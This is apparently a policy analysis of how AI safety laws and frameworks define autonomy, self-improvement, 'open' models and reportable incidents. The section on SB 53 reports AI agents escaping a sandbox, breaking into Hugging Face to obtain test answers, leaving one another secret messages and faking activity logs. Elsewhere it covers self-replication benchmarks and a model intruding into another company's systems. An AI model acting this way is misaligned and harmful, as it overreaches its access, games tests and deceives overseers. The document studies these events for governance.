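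OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no set threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model had already ranked first in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

In the same document, OpenAI took doubt about the model's cyber capability as enough to rate it High, but took doubt about its autonomy as enough to treat it as lacking that ability. A precautionary approach to both would have required the safeguards under either reading. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

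The note in the system card also raises a legal question. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing changes applied if the note materially narrowed the framework, but OpenAI had nothing more to publish if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

California has not publicly resolved any of this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it had announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex by early December. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required misalignment safeguards.

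On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over that break-in. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. No official has publicly challenged OpenAI's interpretation of its own clause, so that interpretation stands for now.

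### What would a cap on "recursive self-improvement" limit?

Two days after Bonta filed the suit, the Governor of California recommended giving the state the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", which he described as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input".

State Senator Josh Becker has since taken up the idea, introducing the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December with Bonta as a sponsor. His *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that leading developers may devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's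 Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

Other proposals would go further than a cap. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that U.S. Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist.

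People use the term for different amounts of automation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues define it as the point when AI "fully automates AI R&D", and OpenAI's framework treats it the same way. In the account of Becker's bill, it means AI systems building more capable successors, which could still involve human help.

If a statute adopted the governor's phrase literally, a laboratory could avoid being covered by having one employee approve each step. That approval would count as human input even if the AI had designed every experiment. A broader definition might cover most stages of AI development, because AI already contributes to them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see today's practice as the beginning of a feedback loop, while others see it as people using better tools.

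Automation of AI research is increasing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that, by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed a July open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research. One of the letter's premises was that the companies are close to fully automating that research. A definition of autonomy that covers only full automation would take effect after most of the change that legislators are worried about.

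A workable definition would therefore need to state a degree of automation below 100 per cent and how to calculate it. Anthropic's 26 per cent could refer to the number of tasks, the hours they would have taken a person or their value to the company, and each would give a different result. The definition would also need to explain "high-level supervision", since a researcher who sets a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday supervises less than one who checks every experiment.

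The law would then have to specify which computing counts. Suppose a model spends a week writing code for the next model's training run. The computing used to write the code seems to count. It is less clear whether the training run, which uses far more computing, also counts. Developers also use models to generate training data, grade other models' answers and test safeguards, and some of that work improves both safety and capability.

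*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by proposing a limit on the computing used to make models more capable, regardless of who does the research. Companies would log all their computing, and auditors would verify how much goes to this work. In the paper's example, a company that is not slowing down devotes 66 per cent of its computing to it. Because the limit would cover experiments by both human researchers and AI systems, nobody would have to decide how much of an experiment was the AI's own work. But it would also restrict ordinary research that has nothing to do with self-improvement.

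In the blog version, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI research. They also think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing, one that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

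Another weakness of capping a share of computing is that the permitted amount grows with the company's stock of chips. Under a 15 per cent limit, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them, rising to 300,000 if it doubled its stock. The quarterly reviews in Becker's bill could correct for this, but only if the Office of Emergency Services lowered the percentage as companies grew.

The waiting period raises the question of when a "new model" begins to exist. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may start using one internally before training has finished. If the waiting period starts at the first saved version, most of it could be over by the time the final version is ready. If it restarts with every version, a company that trains continuously might never be able to use its latest model.

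### Human judgment over weapons

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and could stop.

The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve a new system before development and again before the military fields it. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

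A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense without choosing each target. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it. The commander exercises judgment by deciding where and when to launch it, but may not know which radar it will hit.

The difference mattered in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the terms for military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for defence, but he objected that present AI models were not reliable enough to run them safely.

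The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. In the Pentagon's view, the law and its own directive already determined how much human involvement a weapon needed, and a supplier should not set a separate limit.

The two positions could lead to different answers about a drone like the Harpy if Claude chose its targets, even though they sound close. Anthropic could call the drone fully autonomous because no person selects the target. The Pentagon could reply that a person was involved because a commander decided to launch it. The talks broke down at the end of February, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

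OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published some of the wording. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction resembles Anthropic's condition but applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgment* but has no general requirement for human *control*, so the restriction, read literally, may seldom apply. The published wording cites the directive by its 2023 date, and OpenAI argued that a later change in Pentagon policy would therefore not loosen the contract.

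### Which meanings can anyone measure?

Sustained independent work is the easiest kind of autonomy to measure. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tasks that take experts several days are expensive to create, and success on tidy, self-contained tasks may not carry over to a real company's systems. But the method produces a number that a framework could use, and Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours was already close to such a number. If OpenAI had attached even a rough number to long-range autonomy before February 2026, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex could have been about a test result.

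Testers can measure replication in parts. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining computing power, copying weights and staying in operation. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the groups. It could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble with identity checks. Nobody can safely test the whole sequence on the open internet, where a model's chances depend partly on how well other people defend their computers. A threshold based on the separate tasks is feasible, but a model could cross it and still be unable to keep itself running on the open internet.

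Automated research is harder to measure, although the companies have attached the strictest consequences to it. To reach OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, a model must have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold concerns work across the whole company, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex against it mainly with two sets of tasks. The model had to reproduce changes to OpenAI's own code and diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. It did no better than its predecessor on either set, so OpenAI ruled out the High level.

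The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, reports that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated research tests, so those tests were no longer of much use. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the entry-level researcher threshold mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Those employees know the work well, but a survey of 16 people at the company that wants to release the model is weak evidence on which to base a safeguard.

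OpenAI's Critical threshold has a more objective test, which is whether AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. An auditor could check the dates, but after three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have produced about three new generations. The framework's alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but has no agreed measure. Lawmakers who want to cap recursive self-improvement face the same choice between a late test that can be checked and an earlier one without an agreed measure, so the share of computing used for research is a more practical proxy, despite its loopholes.

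An inspector could tell from a weapon's design whether it selects its own targets after activation. But no test score could determine whether the human judgment was "appropriate", because that depends on the target, the place and the likely presence of civilians. The directive leaves that decision to commanders and senior officials, so the word's practical effect depends on how strictly they apply it.

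## Who counts as "open" when the label brings an exemption?

The label "open" tends to bring exemptions, so developers have a reason to claim it, whereas they usually gain by avoiding terms that trigger duties, such as "frontier model". The EU excuses providers of some open-source models from part of their paperwork, and the White House has reportedly left open-weight models out of its cybersecurity tests. It therefore matters a lot how much a developer must publish to qualify as open.

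### What a developer can publish

For ordinary software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since the late 1990s. The programmer publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and anyone with the code can rebuild the program. AI models have no single equivalent of source code. The weights are enough to run a model and to train it further, but people can learn little from them about how the developer made it. Rebuilding the model would take the training code, the training data and a lot of computing power.

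A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest, under whatever licence it likes. The main definitions ask for different combinations:

| Component | Open-weight model | Open source AI (Open Source Initiative) | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code that runs the model | Usually published | Yes | Enough technical information to use the model and build it into products |
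| Code that trained the model | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Training data | Not needed | A detailed description, and a list of the data that others can obtain | Not needed, though a public summary is a separate duty |
| Documentation | Not needed | Enough about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system | Architecture, capabilities, limitations and instructions for use |
| Licence rights | Any licence | Use, study, modify and share for any purpose | Access, use, modify and distribute without paying |

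"Open" on its own can mean any of these columns, and in political debate it often does.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024, after a year-long public drafting process, it released a counterpart for AI (Open Source Initiative, 2024). The definition requires that anyone be free to use an open source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* reproduces these four freedoms.

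To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. As a compromise on data, the developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and must say where to get any data that is public or for sale. It may withhold data it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it describes them.

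When the Initiative tested its draft on existing models, five passed, including Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, although all four had downloadable weights.

Some free software advocates, including Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, thought the definition far too lax, arguing that nobody can properly study or reproduce a model without its training data. Meta, which had been calling its Llama models open source, objected from the other side. A spokesperson said there was no single definition of open source AI because older definitions did not capture the complexity of modern models.

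The free-software objection is strong for studying a model, because a researcher who wants to know whether a test's questions were in the training data needs to search the data itself, not read a description of it. The objection is weaker for modifying a model, because people nearly always do that by training the published weights further rather than starting from scratch. Meta was right that software definitions don't transfer neatly to AI, but that is a reason to write a new definition, which the Initiative had just done.

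Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) valued the definition mainly for stating clearly what is *not* open source AI, but called its data requirements contentious. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* supported the definition as a defence against "open-washing", which means claiming the reputation or legal benefits of openness while holding back much of what makes it useful.

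The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* has no legal force of its own, and even specialists misdescribe it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) wrongly treats it as requiring developers to release their data. The Initiative is partly to blame, because the FAQ accompanying the definition sums up open source AI as a system available with "all necessary code, data and parameters".

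### "Widely available" and "closed-weight" in American rules

President Biden's 2023 executive order referred to models with "widely available" weights, such as weights posted on the internet, rather than "open" models. It directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models of this kind but did not exempt them from the reporting duty, which depended on compute.

The department's telecommunications agency then asked the public how widely a developer had to distribute weights before they counted as "widely available", suggesting 10,000 or a million recipients as possible thresholds. Weights can become widely available without a licence that makes them open. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor the risks of models with widely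 available weights but not to restrict them for the time being.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Framework for AI Diffusion, best known for limiting chip exports, also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. The restriction, control list entry 4E091, covered only "closed-weight" models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Models whose developers had published the weights were exempt, in keeping with a long-standing principle that export controls don't apply to published information. According to Just Security, one reason for the exemption was the backlash against California's SB 1047, which had covered open models.

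A closed model could also become exempt when another developer released an open one. The rule did not apply to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its lower limit rose whenever a developer published the weights of a stronger model. This makes sense, because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But the stronger model could come from any country, including China. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 a week after the department announced the rule. A release like that could have ended US control over some American weights without any change to the regulation.

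The rule never got that far. *The open weight paradox*, a LessWrong post, reports that the department began to rescind it on 13 May 2025 and told officials not to enforce it. A similar moving threshold remains in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which waives the commitment to protect a model against theft if that model is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

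### What the EU exemption removes

The EU's AI Act gives lighter duties to providers of models released under a "free and open-source licence". They need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build the model into their products. If they are based outside the EU, they also need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, because weights don't show whose work the developer used. (A separate exemption covers complete AI systems, as opposed to models. *Position* (2025), a paper on the Act's effect on researchers, notes that this one excludes high-risk systems.)

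The Act justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and economic growth, and that developers who publish the weights, architecture and instructions have already been transparent. The second reason explains why the exemption covers mostly documentation.

It also helps explain why the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, since publishing the weights doesn't replace the safety duties that label brings and, if anything, makes testing before release more important. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards by further training.

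The Act defined "free and open-source licence" loosely. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) found its overlap with open-source software unclear. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* warned that a strict reading would deny most open-weight models the exemption and subject them to the full systemic-risk duties, while a loose one might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The paper overstates both dangers, since a model with systemic risk has the full duties whatever its licence, and the exemption spares other models only paperwork and the need to appoint a representative. Still, the ambiguity left an opening for abuse. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the exemption as an implicit bargain in which developers get lighter rules for contributing something useful to everyone, and identified a risk of open-washing, in which a company could claim those rules while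 withholding documentation or imposing a restrictive licence.

A month later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) closed much of that opening. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and losing any one of those rights disqualifies it. The guidelines give four examples of terms that do so:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
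- bans on passing the model on
- extra licensing once a user's product passes a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

The provider must not make money from access to the model either. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but it may not charge businesses for a model that academics get free, or offer the model only on its own website with advertisements. Requiring personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security.

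These conditions are looser than the Open Source Initiative's in some respects and stricter in another. The Commission doesn't require training code or detailed information about the data. It also accepts proportionate licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, whereas the Initiative requires licences to allow use for any purpose. But the Commission's rule on monetisation is stricter than traditional open-source licences, which let people sell the software.

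The safety clause is probably the least settled part. One paragraph of the guidelines allows hardly any restriction on use beyond crediting the developer and sharing on the same terms, and another allows these safety restrictions. A company could try to present a commercial restriction as a safety measure, and the Commission would have to judge whether it was proportionate. The Commission's reading doesn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means.

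### Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B under the EU conditions

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 under its own licence. Alibaba released QwQ-32B, the small model that California's advisers counted as frontier, in March 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone can download either model's weights.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba reported 18 trillion tokens for the model family underlying QwQ-32B, which gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before the later reinforcement learning. Both models are above the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models and, on these estimates, below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk.

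| EU condition | Llama 3.1 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | Probably met | Probably met |
| Weights, architecture and usage information public | Met | Probably met |
| Free access | Doubtful: Meta's download form asks for personal details | Met |
| Unrestricted use | Not met: companies with over 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission | Met |
| Modification and distribution | Allowed, with naming and attribution rules | Met |
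| No monetisation | Doubtful, because of the same form | Met: Alibaba's paid hosting is optional |
| **Result** | **No exemption** | **Probably exempt** |

Llama's user threshold disqualifies it from the exemption because it almost exactly matches one of the Commission's disqualifying examples. Meta loses the exemption entirely, even though the threshold affects only a handful of very large companies. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would not have qualified under any licence, because it took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

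The result fits the Act's first reason for the exemption better than its second. A permissive licence does help businesses build on a model. But Meta published a 92-page paper on how it made Llama 3.1, while Alibaba introduced QwQ-32B with a short blog post and had described the underlying models in an earlier report. The public probably knows more about how Llama was made, yet Meta has to write the extra documentation. (Neither company has to hurry. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.)

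The exemption also depends little on how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has a permissive licence and took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it probably qualifies as well, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. Under the guidelines, somebody who downloads such a model and trains away its safeguards takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

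### Audits of openness claims

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested the claims themselves in a 2024 paper on open-washing and the AI Act. They surveyed more than 45 text and image generators, most of which their developers had described as open, and judged each one on 14 features in three groups:

- **Availability:** training code, data and weights for the base model, data and weights for the later tuning stage, and the licence
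- **Documentation:** the code, the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a data sheet
- **Access:** a software package and a programming interface

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse rated each feature as open, partly open or closed. BLOOMZ, from a large research collaboration, and OLMo ranked near the top, with nearly everything published. Meta's Llama models ranked near the bottom. Many of the systems advertised as open source were open-weight at best, and developers most often withheld information about their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggested that some did so to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny, but a developer might also want to keep its data from competitors, and a survey of what companies published can't show which motive applied.

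"Rethinking Open Source Generative AI" concludes that openness has many parts and comes in degrees, and warns against judging it by one feature, such as the licence. That describes openness fairly, but it doesn't give legislators a test for whether an exemption applies. Somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a peer-reviewed paper makes up for missing data. The European Commission chose to rely mainly on the licence, plus a short list of things to publish, which a provider can check quickly.

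Later researchers adapted the approach to other fields. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for music generators, surveyed 110 people in music research, divided its 13 categories into eight essential and five desirable ones, and then scored 16 models. This division brings the method closer to something a law could use. The Dutch audit is now mainly of historical interest, because the most capable open models of 2026 come from developers and product lines it barely covered.

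### Did "open-weight" make the debate clearer?

The term "open-weight" became popular partly in response to such criticism. OpenAI, for example, described its gpt-oss models of August 2025 as open-weight, although "oss" normally stands for open-source software.

For a safety rule, "open-weight" is the more precise term. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, restore its safeguards or withdraw it, whatever the licence says. Licence terms are also unlikely to deter somebody planning a cyberattack. A safety rule for "open-source" models might not cover Llama, because Meta's licence doesn't meet most definitions of open source, but a rule for open-weight models would.

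The case against the term "open-weight" is that it made partial releases respectable. Critics used to say that a model released only as weights wasn't really open source. Now its developer can accurately call it "open-weight" and has less reason to publish data or code. Journalists and politicians then treat "open-weight" and "open source" as equivalent. Xinhua, for instance, describes open-weight models as open source in a broad sense that doesn't require publishing training data or complete code. Developers that disclose very little about how they built their models can therefore receive benefits that lawmakers justified by transparency.

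The EU exemption nominally requires a "free and open-source licence", but in substance it requires open weights, a permissive licence and some instructions. QwQ-32B can therefore qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Excusing developers from some paperwork in return for useful models seems reasonable, but excusing them from safety testing is hard to defend, because published weights don't show whether the developer tested the model well.

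### The White House exemption of 2026

In August 2026 the White House showed technology companies its framework for the voluntary tests that President Trump's June executive order had set up. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), citing three people familiar with the policy, reported that the framework would not apply to "open-source or open-weight" models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as one for open-weight models made by American companies. Xinhua's account, also based on unnamed sources, may reconcile the two. It says that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities would be tested. If so, foreign models would be outside the framework anyway.

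Supporters of open models have good arguments against heavy restrictions. Open models are cheap, and companies can run them without sending sensitive data elsewhere. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading closed models hindered the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Open models also tend to be weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the frontier.

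The framework already has a capability test that would exclude weaker models, whether open or closed. An exemption for models labeled "open" would therefore only affect open-weight models strong enough to meet the test, and nobody could undo their release.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against exempting open models from testing by comparing two versions of one Meta product. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test that a contractor had set up wrongly. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the first and exempting the second merely because of that plan. He is less convincing when he plays down the fact that users can remove the safeguards from open models. People can sometimes do this to closed models too,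 but the company can then cut off their access. Still, that difference is a reason to test open models without their safeguards rather than to exempt them.

Timing is also a problem. The government tests models before release, when their weights are still private, so an exemption for open-weight models must rest on the developer's stated intention. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and promised to release the weights about ten days later, so the model was closed during that time. If an American company made the same promise and then postponed releasing the weights, it would have released an untested closed model. The exemption would need a deadline or a penalty to prevent that.

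Nobody outside the process can check how the White House's AI testing framework defines "open" for its exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers, whom the exemption most concerned, had largely been left out of the preview. The exemption may not have lasted. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the tests.

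Other American proposals attach different consequences to the label, often depending on a model's country of origin. In July senior officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies that they accused of distilling American models, with Moonshot as their main example. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American "open-source" models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights. Uren also notes reports that Beijing was considering export limits on its own companies' open-weight models, so the Chinese government may come to treat openness as a reason to restrict a model.

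Industry has mostly campaigned against a ban on open-weight models. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter, reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers on 2 December to protect access to these models. Amodei denied his critics' accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Under such a rule, calling a model open would give its developer no advantage in the tests. Regulators would still need to know whether the developer planned to publish the weights, because safeguards that work on a company's own servers may stop working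 once someone downloads the model.

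## Why did California's incident rule not cover the 2026 break-ins by AI models?

The terms "frontier model", "dangerous capability" and "open" classify models before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 also has a term for events, "critical safety incident". A frontier developer that discovers one must report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The term had its first serious test in the law's seventh month.

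In July 2026, AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

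### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition, in the text that AGORA reproduces, has four clauses. An event qualifies if it meets any one of them:

- Weights: someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
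- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model or a model's escape from control. Property includes intangible property, so damage to data could count. An early draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

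The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of the definition requires that someone has been hurt. If a model escaped and started interfering with a hospital's computers, the loss-of-control clause would not require a report until a patient was harmed. Before then, the 24-hour deadline could apply only under the deception clause.

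Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the law firm Freshfields notes that only large developers face the penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Applying the definition to the break-in

The clause on model weights is the easiest to rule out, because there is no sign that anyone stole or altered a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets.

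The break-ins fall outside the catastrophe clause because they did too little harm. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks by a model and a model evading its developer's control, but nobody has suggested that the damage came near the $1 billion threshold. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers any harm from such a risk, however small. That reading is strained, because the risk is defined as one of mass casualties or enormous damage, and it hasn't materialised until one of those happens. On the ordinary reading, the clause requires companies to report, within 15 days, only disasters that the state would presumably already know about.

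The loss-of-control clause applies only when the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but no one was killed or injured. The clause would cover an escaped model that caused one broken wrist, but not one that only broke into a company's servers and took its data.

The deception clause is harder to rule out, because it is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for defeating a developer's monitoring.

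The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI here. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as a general exception that expressly exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In the statute, it applies only to the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. As KQED notes, the models had instructions to hack but none to leave their sandbox, and nobody had asked them to falsify logs either.

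The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A prosecutor could argue that hundreds of agents hiding their activity while they attack a company make a billion-dollar attack noticeably more likely. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did limited damage, and that the statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase. Both positions are arguable. Snow gave his answer before the investigation was published. On the later evidence, the case for requiring a report looks stronger than it did on 10 August. The state has not publicly changed its view. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

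### Which condition kept it out?

People have offered three explanations: the models may not have been large enough, they were still being tested, or the harm wasn't serious enough.

SB 53's compute threshold could in principle have excluded the event. All four clauses cover only incidents involving a frontier model, which must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the law only encourages reports about other models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. She may have meant compute or the severity of incidents. But Snow and the spokesperson didn't mention the size of the models in their statements, and both addressed whether the incident was serious enough. Removing the compute threshold would not have made the July event reportable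 under the weights, catastrophe or loss-of-control clauses.

SB 53 covers unreleased models in several ways, so a lack of such coverage mostly doesn't explain the reporting gap. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Incident reports must state whether internal use of a model was involved, and large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only the public transparency report is not required until deployment. The idea that the law ignores unreleased models comes partly from OpenAI's request to extend it to models in training or evaluation. One of the two models had already been released, according to a Politico account quoted in the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

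(There is one way in which being unfinished could matter. The statute defines a frontier model by the compute already used to train it, so a model that escapes halfway through training may not have crossed the line yet.)

The harm conditions therefore excluded the break-in from the loss-of-control clause. Without the words about death and bodily injury, that clause would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, assuming the models were over the compute line. The Assembly's paper likewise describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves out the deception clause, the one that might have applied.

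The state's proposals fit this explanation too. On 18 November the governor's office released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor summarises one of its recommendations as expanding safety incident reporting. If the state thought OpenAI had broken the existing rule, it would be more likely to enforce that rule than to ask for a wider one.

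### Would a report have made a difference?

A duty to report the Hugging Face attack might have added little. The Assembly's paper dates the hacking to 9–13 July, and OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. That would have met a 15-day deadline even if OpenAI had known about the attack from the first day.

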